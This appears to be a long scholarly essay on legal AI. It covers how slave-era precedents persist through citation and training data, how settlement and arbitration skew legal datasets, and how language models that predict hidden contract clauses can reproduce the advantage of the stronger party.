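Someone who says that slavery taints a precedent may mean that abolition ended the precedent's legal force, that slavery shaped the rule, or that citing the precedent insults the people it treated as property. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

In his earlier article *Citing Slavery* (2020), Simard questioned the authority of slave cases in general. In Zietlow's account in Jotwell, he argues that all of them take for granted that people can be property. Amy, for instance, could be inherited only because she could be owned. The law has since rejected that premise, but the rule about wills doesn't need it, as Highers's opinion shows by applying the rule to a farm. A ruling on who owned an enslaved woman's newborn child does depend on the premise, so it no longer applies to anything.

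Judges have never treated abolition as a reason to discard slave cases in general. After the Civil War, they even enforced debts that buyers still owed for enslaved people who had since been freed. Courts also still cite *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), in which the Supreme Court overturned the kidnapping conviction of a white man who had seized a Black family and forced them into slavery. The Daily Record's *Law school project finds slavery citations still being used today* (2025) reports that 274 later rulings cite the case. In 2016, a federal appeals judge used it to explain the limits of Congress's power over gambling on college sports.

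Lawyers can shun a precedent that no court has overruled. They were reluctant to cite *Korematsu v. United States*, which upheld the removal of Japanese Americans to detention camps, even before Chief Justice Roberts repudiated it in 2018. They found the holding itself shameful. By contrast, *Gannaway*'s holding on wills is not shameful, and abolition gives a court no reason to abandon it under any theory of mistaken precedent.

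### When origin is evidence about a rule

The claim that slavery shaped the content of legal rules could be criticized as a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. A rule about wills that works well still does so even if it comes from a case about a will that disposed of Amy, an enslaved person.

But the origin of a claim can be evidence when people accept the claim on trust. If sailors rely on a map only because its maker is supposed to have surveyed the coast, it matters whether he did, until they check the coast themselves. A judge who follows precedent is often like sailors who have not checked. The legal scholars William Landes and Richard Posner argued from origin when they wrote that a rule built on precedent represents "the accumulated experience of many judges". If origin can count in favor of a rule, it can also count against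 it, for example when the judges were trying to protect slavery.

One way to check a rule is to ask whether courts elsewhere reached it independently of slavery. English judges apply a very similar principle to wills, which counts in favor of the rule in *Gannaway*. They put themselves in the testator's armchair and consider what he knew when he signed.

Another useful question is whether the rule depends on a fact that was true of enslaved people but is false of what the rule covers now. Under the doctrine of adverse possession, someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. Simard credits American judges in slave cases with first extending the doctrine to movable property. In 1798 a South Carolina court protected a buyer who had held enslaved people for four years, and in 1809 the U.S. Supreme Court treated five years' possession of a man named Ben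 the same way. A Tennessee court later warned that without such a rule, owners would try to take enslaved people back by force. By 1918 judges had relied on these cases in disputes over a diamond pin, a watch and the rights to a stage version of *The Count of Monte Cristo*.

The doctrine is fair to the original owner only if she can find out who has her property. Land stays where it is, and an enslaver could usually trace a person, who was hard to hide and could tell others where he came from. But a stolen painting can hang in a private house for decades, so an owner who reported the theft and kept searching may still lose it. The doctrine's origin helps explain this flaw, but critics had already found the flaw by looking at stolen art, and a judge could fix it without knowing where the doctrine came from.

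John Townshend of Maryland left a will that freed the more than fifty people he owned and gave them over 1,400 acres of land. His brother and nephew claimed that he suffered from a delusion that God would punish him if he didn't free them. In *Townshend v. Townshend* (1848), Maryland's highest court overturned a decision in favor of the will and pointed to evidence that it was the product of delusion. After years of further litigation, the people he had tried to free were still enslaved. The case was among the first in America to recognize the insane delusion rule, which lets courts strike down parts of a will that result from a deranged belief.

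Slavery probably did influence what these judges were willing to call a delusion, since courts of the time rarely treated a religious belief as insane. Slavery is less likely to be the source of the rule itself. An English court had applied it to wills in 1826, and courts in New York and Pennsylvania adopted it within five years of *Townshend* without citing that case. But the rule can lead judges to mistake unpopular opinions for madness. In 1947 a New Jersey court used it against a woman who had left her estate to the National Women's Party, which campaigned for equal rights. Slavery presumably had nothing to do with that decision, so the problem seems to lie in the rule itself as well as its history.

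Simard's example of *Greenwood v. Curtis* (1810) is more speculative. Massachusetts's highest court announced that it would not enforce foreign contracts that set a "pernicious and detestable" example. It then let a slave trader collect $4,481.41, reasoning that he was suing over a debt of money, not a sale of people. Simard suspects that the judges wanted to spare northern merchants who did business with the South, and that by not applying the exception in such an easy case, they left later courts with a vague rule. But he also suggests that they may simply have disliked the debtor, and he concedes that it may be impossible to prove definitively that slavery influenced any one case.

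He thinks courts should be most willing to reconsider a rule when slavery clearly influenced the decision that established it, that decision changed the law in an important way, and the rule now does harm. The harm matters most, because it is a reason to reconsider a rule with any history. The link to slavery adds a reason to give less weight to how long judges have followed the rule.

### The harm of citing them

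Simard argues that judges fail to consider the "dignitary harms" that citing slave cases may cause. Zietlow, in Jotwell, describes these as harms to the enslaved people in the lawsuits and to their descendants, and compares the cases to Confederate statues in public places. This objection applies to *Gannaway* as much as to *Townshend*, because it does not depend on whether the rule in the case is a good one.

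If this is right, a judge could still keep the rule by citing another decision for it or by saying in a sentence who Amy was. But a brief acknowledgment may not accomplish much. In 2007 a Maryland court remarked in a footnote that *Townshend* was a "startling example" of how much American society and law had changed, but still relied on it.

Replacing slave cases with other citations also makes them easier to forget. Bicoy and colleagues found that 139 of the northern decisions, almost half, name at least one enslaved person, and they hope that families and historians will use these records. Noting in the citation what the case was about seems better than leaving that out or citing a different case.

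### What a language model sees

In a model's training data, modern opinions mostly mention *Gannaway* as a citation for a rule about wills. Each opinion that repeats the rule makes the model slightly more likely to reproduce its wording, and the passage about Barney Fuller's farm doesn't connect the rule with Amy. If the training data also includes the 1860 opinion, the model may be able to describe her case, but a user would have to know to ask about it.

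After one or two more citations, even a careful lawyer would miss the connection to slavery. In *McDaniel v. Baskerville* (1856), a Virginia husband tried to recover an enslaved man named Asa, whom a trustee had sold. Only three later opinions cite the case, the last of them from 1941, mainly to support the rule that a living trustee must be a party to any suit to set aside a deed the trustee made. But Simard found 21 further opinions that cite those three, including a 2019 Virginia Supreme Court decision that mentions the rule in connection with foreclosure sales. Even under the current *Bluebook* rule, only direct citations need a label, so the 2019 decision would not have to mention Asa.

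Software that ranks cases by their citations also fails to account for slavery. PageRank, an algorithm Google developed for web pages, can score a case by the probability that a reader following citations at random would reach it. The Caselaw Access Project supplies such scores, and the average for Simard's slave cases did not differ significantly from that of his general sample. If a chatbot used these scores to choose which cases to rely on, every citation of a slave case would help raise that case's ranking, whether or not the citation acknowledged slavery.

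A developer could label the cases in a legal corpus that appear on the Citing Slavery Project's list, which would lose less information than removing old cases from the training data. The model could then learn that *Gannaway* was about Amy and her children. But the same label would appear on *Gannaway*, where the rule about wills is sound, and on the case about Ben, where the rule works badly for stolen paintings.

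## What legal datasets record and what they leave out

A developer can label a slave case only if the case is in the corpus. Most disputes never produce a document that a dataset could include. There are good reasons to think these missing disputes differ from the recorded ones, which would make the dataset unrepresentative of disputes as a whole.

### What the main collections contain

Much of the open case law from the United States comes from Harvard's Caselaw Access Project and from CourtListener, the nonprofit Free Law Project's free database, which adds newer opinions and court filings. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) combined CourtListener's material with statutes, contracts, agency decisions and other documents, from 35 sources in all. Pile of Law makes up 42% of MultiLegalPile, a collection in 24 languages, according to figures in *A Comprehensive Survey on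 Legal Summarization* (2025).

In *The KL3M Data Project* (2025), Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz gathered documents they judged safe to use under copyright and contract law. *The Material Contracts Corpus* (Adelson and Nyarko, 2025) collects contracts that public companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) describes models trained on Collaborative Open Legal Data, a very large set of court opinions.

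| Collection | Size | Country and period | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caselaw Access Project | 6,773,632 decisions | US, 1658–2020 | Court decisions |
| Pile of Law | About 256 GB | Mostly US, various periods | Opinions, court filings, laws, contracts, agency decisions |
| MultiLegalPile | 689 GB | EU, US and others | EU law, Pile of Law, legal web pages, national sources |
| KL3M | 132 million documents | Mostly US, some EU and UK | Company filings, patents, court records, laws |
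| Material Contracts Corpus | Over 1 million contracts | US, 2000–2023 | Public companies' contracts |
| Collaborative Open Legal Data | 8.3 million opinions | US | Court opinions |

CUAD, a 2021 dataset for training software to review contracts, is much smaller than Pile of Law. Legal experts marked important clauses in its 510 contracts, which come from SEC filings. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026) covers American local ordinances, and *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025) contains Canadian decisions, partly to support work for people on low incomes. Pile of Law lacks British judgments because the main free website for them forbids users to store copies, but the Cambridge Law Corpus includes some of them.

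Legal datasets contain far more of some kinds of document than others. SEC filings account for about 72% of the text in KL3M, nearly 60 times as much as its collection of court opinions. Pile of Law has almost a million contracts from SEC filings but only 50 sets of terms of service. Employment agreements are among the most common documents in the Material Contracts Corpus, but SEC filing rules specifically cover executives' contracts, so few of the agreements are likely to be with ordinary employees such as warehouse workers.

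Legal datasets contain many claims by ordinary people where an agency has to write a decision on each one. Pile of Law includes about 840,000 decisions of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, each on a veteran's request for more benefits from the government. It also has about 32,000 decisions of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions.

Datasets for general language models also include several of these sources. The Pile, a widely used collection from 2020, contained CourtListener's opinions. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) has 6.7 million cases from CourtListener and the Caselaw Access Project. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) also uses both sources, which together supply about 1.8% of its two trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). For the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA had another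 language model write 5.4 million summaries of cases from the Caselaw Access Project and used the summaries in pre-training. A summary of *Gannaway* could easily keep the rule about wills but leave out Amy.

The companies behind the best-known chatbots do not publish full lists of their training data, so outsiders cannot tell which of these collections the models were trained on.

### From grievance to dataset

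A warehouse worker who believes her employer has underpaid her by $4,000 first has to find help. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. The report found that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, with more than 90% of their substantial civil legal problems. Some go to court alone, but many presumably give up.

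Her employment contract may also keep her out of court. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker, who usually does not publish the result. In 2018 the labor scholar Alexander Colvin estimated that such clauses covered more than half of nonunion private-sector workers in the United States, or about 60 million people. Their disputes can still reach a court if one side contests whether the clause is valid. A legal corpus may therefore contain many opinions about arbitration clauses but very few about the wage disputes sent to arbitration.

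When a worker can sue, her employer may pay her to drop the claim. Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, reports that about half of personal injury claims in which the victim has a lawyer end before anyone files a lawsuit. Klerman and Lee's 2025 research review, *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, reports that about two-thirds of cases filed in the United States settle. In other countries the share is often 20% or less, so settlement keeps a smaller share of cases out of their case law. A settled American case often ends with a short notice of dismissal that does not mention money.

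Many people take no part in the lawsuits against them. Engstrom quotes a Pew Charitable Trusts estimate that debt-collection suits in the United States rose from less than 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, or from one in nine civil cases to one in four. Pew also found that, where data existed, more than 70% of these suits ended in a default judgment for the collector. Judges don't have to write opinions explaining default judgments. Two years of debt suits at the 2013 rate would outnumber all the decisions in the Caselaw Access Project, which cover more than 350 years.

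Even a full trial may leave little text. Hylton and Kim (2023), in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, explain that trial judges have many more cases than appeals judges and less time to write about each. A jury often makes the main decision, and other trial courts do not have to follow that decision, so the judge has little reason to write an opinion. The examples of CourtListener's sources in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) also omit state trial courts, which hear most eviction and debt suits.

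If the worker appeals and gets a written decision, it may be "unpublished", as more than 80% of federal appeals decisions are. Despite the name, most of these decisions are online, but they are not binding precedent and many are short. Short decisions can be lost when developers clean their data. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, for example, excluded every opinion shorter than 500 tokens, or about a page.

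The two sides' filings are harder to get than the decision. PACER, the federal courts' online system, charges ten cents a page for most documents. Volunteers use CourtListener's RECAP archive to share many of the documents they have bought, and the archive supplied almost 17 million documents to KL3M. RECAP's coverage is therefore probably best for cases whose documents somebody was willing to pay for.

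People with little money are likely to be overrepresented among those missing from published opinions, such as workers who couldn't find a lawyer and debtors who never responded to a lawsuit. People with strong claims can also be missing, because the other side paid them to settle. Someone who knew the law only from published opinions could underestimate both how often people get nothing and how often they get paid.

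### A hundred falls in a shop

A selection effect is a distortion caused by systematic differences between recorded and unrecorded cases. Suppose 100 people slip and fall in a retailer's shops in one year. Fifty have strong claims because staff had left a spill on the floor for hours, and the other 50 have weak claims because the spill was only seconds old. The retailer's lawyers recognize 45 of the strong claims and settle them. They fight the remaining 55, of which five are strong.

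If the courts decide every case correctly and publish an opinion in each, the customers win five of the 55 cases, or 9%. A reader of the opinions would infer that people who fall in shops almost never have a good claim, although half of them did and the retailer had to pay all of those. A chatbot that learned this win rate might tell the next customer not to pursue a claim, even if she fell on a spill that was three hours old.

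### Why some disputes settle and others do not

The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the best-known account of such selection effects in 1984. In their model, the facts of each dispute lie on a line. If a customer falls in a shop, for example, the line could represent how careless the staff were. The law sets a cutoff, and the customer wins if the facts are at or beyond it. Both sides know the cutoff, but each estimates the facts with some random error and uses its own estimate to work out how likely the customer is to win.

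They go to trial if they cannot find a price that both prefer to a trial. If *p* is the customer's estimate of her chance of winning and *d* is the retailer's estimate of the same chance, the condition is

*p* − *d* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *J* is the money at stake, *C* is what a trial would cost the two sides together and *S* is what a settlement would cost them. A trial is more likely when they disagree strongly about her chances and when the cost of a trial is small compared with the stakes.

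Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10,000 more than settling. The customer thinks the facts are right at the cutoff, so she puts her chance of winning at 50% and will not settle for less than $40,000. The retailer sees the facts as more favorable to itself by one standard deviation of the error, so it puts her chance at 16% and will pay at most $26,000. They go to trial because the least she will accept is more than the most it will pay.

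Now suppose they disagree about the facts by the same amount, but both believe the staff were clearly careful. Klerman and Lee calculate that her estimate might be 2.2% and the retailer's 0.1%. She would expect to lose money at trial, and the retailer would pay up to $10,100 to avoid one, so both have reason to settle. Clear cases therefore tend to settle and close ones to go to trial.

As both sides get better at predicting results, only cases very near the cutoff still go to trial, and customers win about half of them. If a legislature moved the cutoff in the customers' favor, different cases would be close, but customers would still win about half of those that went to trial. Priest and Klein concluded that a win rate cannot show whether the law favors plaintiffs or defendants.

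This prediction assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake. If the retailer expects a defeat to encourage other claims, losing the $100,000 case might cost it $300,000 in the long run. With equal stakes, it would fight the customer who wants $40,000 if it thought her chance of winning was below 30%. With $300,000 at stake, it would fight her only if it thought her chance was below 10%, and otherwise pay. She and customers like her would then lose most of the cases that went to trial. This is a formal version of Galanter's argument that repeat players settle the cases that could set a bad precedent.

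### How well the model has held up

Klerman and Lee find strong evidence that cases that go to trial are not a random sample of disputes. In what may be the best test, experts reviewed insurers' files on settled and tried medical malpractice claims and judged whether the doctor had made an error. Only 10% of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those that did not. At these rates, if half of all claims involved an error, only about 30% of tried claims would. This distortion is smaller than in the retailer's case but still large.

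Evidence is mixed on whether a case's value affects its chance of going to trial. A study of New York City cases by Klerman, Lee and others found that settlements were worth about as much on average as going to trial, which suggests that value had little or no effect on which cases settled. In the Tax Court, however, cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial.

Nearly every study that looked for the predicted 50% win rate found a different figure, although one found rates close to 50% where trials were rare. Priest and Klein had inferred that 99% of American cases settled from the fact that only 1% went to trial. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial, and only about two-thirds of cases settle. At that settlement rate, there is no reason to expect win rates close to 50%.

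There is only weak evidence that unequal stakes affect who wins at trial. One study of many types of case found that plaintiffs won 3.8% less often when the defendant had more to lose, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Malpractice plaintiffs also have a low win rate at trial, as the theory predicts when defendants have reputations to protect. But unequal information could also explain that low rate, because doctors usually know better than patients whether there was an error, and in models where one side is better informed, that side tends to win more of the cases that go to trial. Which explanation is right may not matter much to someone reading a legal corpus, because repeat players often have both more at stake and better information.

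Win rates also seem to reveal more than Priest and Klein thought. In recessions, people who lose their jobs are more likely to sue for discrimination, presumably including some with weaker claims. If selection hid all differences in case quality, the win rate at trial would stay the same, but in one study it fell. A change in the win rate over time, or a difference between judges, can therefore be informative even when the rate itself is misleading.

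Engstrom expects the distortion to grow. Walmart has worked with a law firm and a technology company on software that reportedly predicts how a case will end, partly from who the customer's lawyer is. A company with such a tool can settle quickly with people who have good claims and good lawyers, and fight the rest. Engstrom calls this the "litigation of losers". This practice could also lower damages, because judges in many states decide whether an award is reasonable by comparing it with past awards for similar injuries. Engstrom's prediction depends on one side having much better data than the other. If plaintiffs' lawyers had equally good software, the remaining trials would be close cases, not hopeless ones, under Priest and Klein's model. A well-informed defendant also sometimes has a reason to share what it knows, since this can persuade the other side to settle.

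### Why a larger corpus does not help

Suppose someone collects a thousand times as many opinions about falls in shops, and retailers everywhere settle in the same pattern. Customers win in 5,000 of the 55,000 opinions, which is still 9%. A careful reader would have put the rate between about 4% and 20% with 55 opinions, and can now put it between 8.9% and 9.3%. The estimate is much more precise, but the rate still has almost nothing to do with how many customers had good claims.

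No method of reading the opinions can fix this without information or an assumption about the settlements. If only 55 people had fallen, five of them with strong claims, and the retailer had never settled, the courts would have written the same 55 opinions.

One benefit of a larger corpus is that a model trained on 5,000 winning cases instead of five has more chances to learn that the age of a spill matters. It may then give good advice to a customer who mentions how old the spill was. Its advice will be worse if she leaves this out, or if the retailer settled for a reason that opinions seldom mention, such as a lawyer's record of winning.

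The standard statistical correction, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, needs data on settled cases as well as litigated ones. Hylton and Kim note that researchers rarely have such data outside a few fields such as medical malpractice, where insurers keep records. They propose a way to estimate what affects damages using only appeal opinions. Their method treats the number of lawyers and the length of the opinion as rough signs of how much a case cost to litigate, then uses them to estimate which cases would have settled. This could reduce the error, but only if their assumptions about why people settle are roughly right, which researchers cannot confirm from the opinions.

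### Records that could fill the gaps

Court dockets would help most with cases that were filed but never led to a written opinion. A docket is a court's running list of what happened in a case, so it can show that a debtor never answered the suit or that a tenant had no lawyer. Researchers could use dockets to count how many suits are filed for each opinion written. KL3M and Pile of Law both contain docket material, but most of it comes from federal courts, while most debt and eviction suits are in state courts. Dockets also rarely give the terms of a settlement.

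Legal-aid offices are one of the few possible sources of information about claims that nobody filed. Their records could show what problems people had when they asked for help and how many people the office turned away. The records would still miss everyone who never asked, and lawyers must keep what clients tell them confidential.

Most settlement data is in private hands. Most large American car insurers have used a program called Colossus, which recommends a settlement range based on a large database of past claims. According to Engstrom, a consulting firm's review for the insurer Allstate found that payments on claims processed with Colossus fell by around 20%. Injured drivers have no comparable database for checking whether an offer is fair. The legal scholar Stephen Yeazell has proposed a public one that would list how much each plaintiff claimed, where the suit was filed and what it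 settled for. Engstrom likes the idea but thinks it is unlikely to happen, partly because so many claims settle before there is any court file.

More complete records would also expose people with reasons to keep their cases private. Landlords often check eviction dockets and may reject a tenant over an old case that she won. Some gaps in legal datasets exist to protect people from such harm. Henderson and colleagues report that German courts remove all identifying details from judgments, while American federal courts usually publish the names of both sides. Even the US government keeps immigration and Social Security disability applications private and releases veterans' cases under pseudonyms. A pseudonym may not be enough, because the facts of a case can identify someone and language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

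Publishing only totals would avoid much of this risk. If the retailer disclosed that it had settled 45 claims over old spills, nobody would learn a customer's name, and a researcher could correct the 9% win rate. But the totals would not give a language model any text about those 45 falls, so its training data would still consist mostly of cases that the customers lost.

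## Bargaining power in contracts and in the models that read them

A written contract exists even if the parties never have a dispute, whereas a settled claim may leave no text behind. Tenants rarely change the wording of a lease they sign, so the lease shows what the landlord wanted and what the tenant tolerated. A model trained on many such documents could learn what contracts usually contain and which side they usually favor.

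### Forms that nobody negotiates

The legal scholar Friedrich Kessler gave the classic account of standard-form contracts in 1943. A customer who dislikes an insurer's terms can go elsewhere only if a rival offers better ones, and often the insurer has no rivals or they all use the same clauses. The customer then has to accept the whole form or do without insurance. Kessler thought courts enforcing such forms in the name of freedom of contract were in effect letting large companies write law for their customers.

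Margaret Radin's *Boilerplate* (2013) focuses more on rights that legislatures have already granted. A statute may give customers a remedy for faulty goods, for example, while the seller's form makes every customer give it up. Radin calls this problem "democratic degradation" (quoted in Furth-Matzkin, *The Harmful Effects of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, 2019). AI companies use one-sided forms too. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), which analyzed the terms of generative AI services, found that these terms make consumers solely liable for their use of a service without assuring them of its quality.

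Standard forms also have advantages. Few people want to negotiate a phone contract, and a company that saves money through a harsh clause might pass some of the savings on to customers. Competition could improve the terms if enough customers compared them, but few do. Furth-Matzkin cites a study in which only one or two software buyers in a thousand looked at the license before they bought.

### What 170,000 leases contain

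The largest study of American home leases, *Leases as Forms* (Hoffman and Strezhnev, 2021), covers Philadelphia. It uses documents that landlords attached to eviction suits from 2005 to 2019, which a local legal aid organization had downloaded. Hoffman and Strezhnev converted the scans to text, identified about 170,000 leases and searched them for the typical wording of four clauses. The table gives the results for private leases without a housing subsidy, except for the as-is figure, which comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's (2022) report on the study.

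| Clause | What it does | Would a Pennsylvania court enforce it? | Share of leases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice waiver | Lets the landlord sue for eviction without the usual 15 to 30 days' notice | Probably | 67% |
| Exculpatory clause | Frees the landlord from liability for negligence | Almost never | About 60% |
| As-is clause | Waives the tenant's right to a habitable home | Usually not | About 50% |
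| Holdover penalty | Charges a multiple of the rent if the tenant stays too long | Probably not | 12% |

These clauses became much more common over the period. They were also more common in the leases of richer, whiter tenants, the opposite of what one would expect if landlords forced the worst terms on people with the least choice. Hoffman and Strezhnev attribute both findings to shared templates, which were the source of about half the leases in the study. Landlord associations drafted the original forms, and websites now sell such forms cheaply to small landlords who once used their own leases or a spoken agreement. The shared forms generally contain worse terms than the leases they replace.

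Landlords almost never vary their leases from one tenant to the next. A Philadelphia lawyer who drafted a popular form told a student researcher that landlords treat it "like the Bible". A harsh clause may therefore mean only that the landlord bought the usual form, which an organized group of landlords had written without tenants' involvement, and not that the particular tenant was in a weak position. This makes Kessler's account less persuasive as an explanation of individual leases, but templates still give their drafters influence over thousands of tenants.

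The study has a selection problem of its own, since it includes only leases from eviction suits. Rents in the sample were close to typical rents in the same neighborhoods, which is reassuring but doesn't show what landlords who never evict put in their leases. *On the Unexpected Use of Unenforceable Contract Terms*, Furth-Matzkin's earlier study of 70 Boston-area leases, offers some support, having found at least one unenforceable clause in 51 of them.

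### Why void clauses still matter

Some clauses have no legal force. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 15F*, for instance, voids a tenant's promise to give up a jury trial. A landlord cannot enforce a void clause in court if the tenant objects, but the tenant has to know she can object.

Furth-Matzkin tested what happens when tenants don't know their rights. She had 397 Massachusetts residents read and sign one of three leases. One lease acknowledged that the landlord was liable for negligence, one disclaimed all liability, and one didn't mention liability. The participants then imagined that they had complained about a leaking roof and that, two months later, rain had come through and ruined their television. Massachusetts law makes the landlord pay in this situation, and in 2011 the state's highest court held a landlord liable over a leaking roof despite a disclaimer in the lease.

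People who had signed the void disclaimer were about eight times as likely to bear the cost themselves as those whose lease acknowledged the landlord's liability. In a second experiment, a void clause made people less likely to look up their rights online, and it still affected the beliefs about the law of those who did. In a third, accurate information about their rights reduced the effect considerably. The disputes were imagined, and a real tenant with a ruined television might try harder. But in a survey of Massachusetts tenants, 51% of those who had experienced a problem with their rental said they looked at the lease because of it.

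A landlord can sometimes win a judgment based on a void clause. In Axios' *Landlords are inserting more illegal terms in leases, study finds* (2021), Hoffman said that tenants often miss their eviction hearings, and the landlord wins by default even if the clause the tenant broke was illegal.

### Guessing a hidden clause

When a dispute turns on something the contract doesn't cover, a court may supply the missing term, which lawyers call filling a gap. Many scholars have assumed that the rest of the contract is little help with this, so that judges must fall back on general rules or their own sense of good policy. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested that assumption. (Hoffman is also one of the two researchers behind the Philadelphia study.)

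The researchers took real contracts, hid one clause in each and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four possible outcomes, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Because the researchers knew the hidden clause, they could mark the answers right or wrong, which is rarely possible in legal interpretation.

The first contract was between a rapper and a booking agency. In the dispute, the rapper slipped shortly before a concert and had to cancel. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission anyway, unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

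In the second example, an injured worker hires a law firm for a third of whatever he recovers before a lawsuit, or 40% after one. The next day his employer offers him $60,000, and he takes it without asking the firm. The hidden clause makes him pay the full fee, about $20,000.

The third contract was between a tea company and the supplier of its bottles. The tea company told the supplier that it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause let the supplier bill for stock it held because of such a forecast.

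The 465 lay readers were right 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time. That difference is not statistically significant. Six language models averaged 88.3%, with scores ranging from 70% for GLM 5.1 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The models' lead over lay readers depended on the contract. Only 32% of lay readers got the rapper's case right, while the leading models scored above 90%. In the bottle case, the models did no better than lay readers. All 84 model runs that answered the first bottle question correctly were then wrong about what price the supplier could charge, and nearly all of them chose the price listed at the start of the contract.

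Arbel and Hoffman then had models prepare similar questions on 119 commercial contracts, almost all filed with the SEC in 2025 or 2026. The six models averaged 87%. They did best on highly standardized documents such as promissory notes (98%) and less well on employment agreements (76%) and promises to cover another party's losses (61%). Two of the models finished training before 112 of these contracts were filed and scored about as well on those 112 as on the full set, so memory of the documents doesn't explain the result.

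### Where the right answers came from

A model can guess a hidden clause from the text around it or from what such contracts usually contain. To test which the models were doing, Arbel and Hoffman withheld the contracts and gave the models only a title and the question. Accuracy fell to 68%. It dropped almost to chance for the rapper's contract but did not fall for the other two. Without reading the injured worker's agreement, the models could tell that the law firm would get its fee.

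Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the particular contract. The test without contracts had a similar result. The models scored 63 points above chance with the contract and 43 points, about two-thirds as much, without it. But with only three contracts, this is a rough average of very different cases.

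They also rewrote the contracts to favor the other side, for example the buyer instead of the seller, but kept the questions and possible answers the same. The models' predictions shifted toward the party with more leverage under the new wording. This suggests that the models used the visible clauses as evidence of who had the upper hand and predicted a hidden clause that fit, as a good lawyer probably would.

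However, the models didn't shift enough. Their accuracy on the rewritten contracts was only 60%, and Arbel and Hoffman call them "excessively obstinate". The models showed a similar weakness on the 119 contracts, where they were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual legal or market rule and 59.8% of the time when it departed from that rule. All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a usual rule. The exact figures are only suggestive, because another model decided which clauses counted as unusual.

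This weakness matters for anyone who has negotiated an exception. If a tenants' union wins a clause that lets its members subtract repair costs from the rent, the models tend to miss that kind of term. Doyle and Tucker found a similar weakness with legal rules that few states share. However, an unusual term can also favor the stronger party. A 60% score is also still slightly above the lawyers' average on the original three contracts.

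### A tenant without a notice clause

Suppose a Philadelphia lease frees the landlord from liability for negligence and has the tenant accept the apartment as is, but has no clause on notice before an eviction. The landlord finds out that the tenant keeps a dog, which the lease forbids, and sues to evict her the next morning. Pennsylvania law gives the tenant at least 15 days' notice unless she has waived it. The landlord argues that the tenant would have agreed to a waiver if anyone had thought to include one.

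As a prediction, this is probably right. Two-thirds of the private leases in the Philadelphia study waive or shorten notice, and the other clauses in this lease make a waiver even more likely. Hoffman and Strezhnev report how many leases have one, two, three or all four of the clauses they searched for. Their figures imply that roughly three-quarters or more of the leases with both an exculpatory clause and an as-is clause also waive notice. Among leases with none of the other three clauses, fewer than half do. A model that predicts contracts well would therefore predict the waiver, and would give it a higher probability because the rest of the lease is so harsh.

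Yet a court would almost certainly refuse to enforce the exculpatory clause, and usually the as-is clause too. If the prediction decided the case, two clauses with little or no legal force would have helped the landlord get a third that is enforceable. The tenant would lose at least 15 days to find a lawyer or rehome the dog, because other landlords' forms don't give their tenants those days.

Terms that the parties would have agreed to are not necessarily fair. A tenant would probably sign a lease that waives her notice period, since tenants often sign such leases, but that is little evidence of whether she should lose it. The more accurately a model predicts what she would have signed, the more reliably it will reproduce the landlord's advantage.

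European consumer law has a separate fairness test. Under a 1993 directive, a term that the consumer did not individually negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and duties to the consumer's detriment. A term can fail this test even if every company in the market uses it. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) has models apply a version of the test to terms of service. The models look for clauses such as those that let a company change the terms on its own or that bind people merely because they used a website.

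A judge in the dog case would probably apply the statutory notice period. But a landlord who asks a chatbot to fill in a lease's missing terms doesn't have to persuade a judge. If the chatbot adds the waiver and the tenant signs, she has given up her right to notice.

### Should courts use these predictions?

Arbel and Hoffman propose that each side could submit a model's prediction as evidence, along with the model's version, the prompt and the settings. The other side could run its own test, and the judge would still decide the case, weighing both predictions and giving reasons. They argue that this evidence would be easier to challenge than a judge's private intuition about what the parties would have wanted. Businesses could also name a model in the contract, using what Arbel and Hoffman call a "Choice of Model" clause, so that neither side could look for a favorable one after a dispute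 began.

They are more hesitant about consumer contracts, in which nobody bargained over the terms, and they accept that the predictions may favor companies. But they doubt that the main alternative, asking what consumers reasonably expect, is better. People learn what to expect from the contracts they have already signed, so a survey of tenants might also favor the landlord, and it would cost more. I think this is a good argument against relying on surveys, but a court can instead apply a rule that a legislature chose with weaker parties in mind, such as the notice period. A Choice of Model clause would also do little for a tenant if it were in the landlord's form, since the landlord's side would have picked the model.

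The experiment has limits, most of which Arbel and Hoffman discuss. The parties had agreed on the hidden clauses, so the rest of the contract may contain more clues to them than to a clause nobody ever wrote. The method also doesn't help when the parties left a gap because they disagreed, and it could produce serious errors when the parties come from communities with their own customs. Arbel and Hoffman mention an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel that disagreed about whether a Passover engagement included a second Seder. Asking several models protects against error less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

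### Do models write or overlook one-sided terms?

There is little direct evidence on whether models favor one side when they draft or review contracts. The closest test is in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*. Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, cheap models draft nearly 9,000 clauses for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. A panel of language models graded the clauses for legal risk, and people checked about a tenth of them. The panel rated 27% of the consumer clauses as problematic or potentially unenforceable, against 22% of the business clauses and 19% of the government ones.

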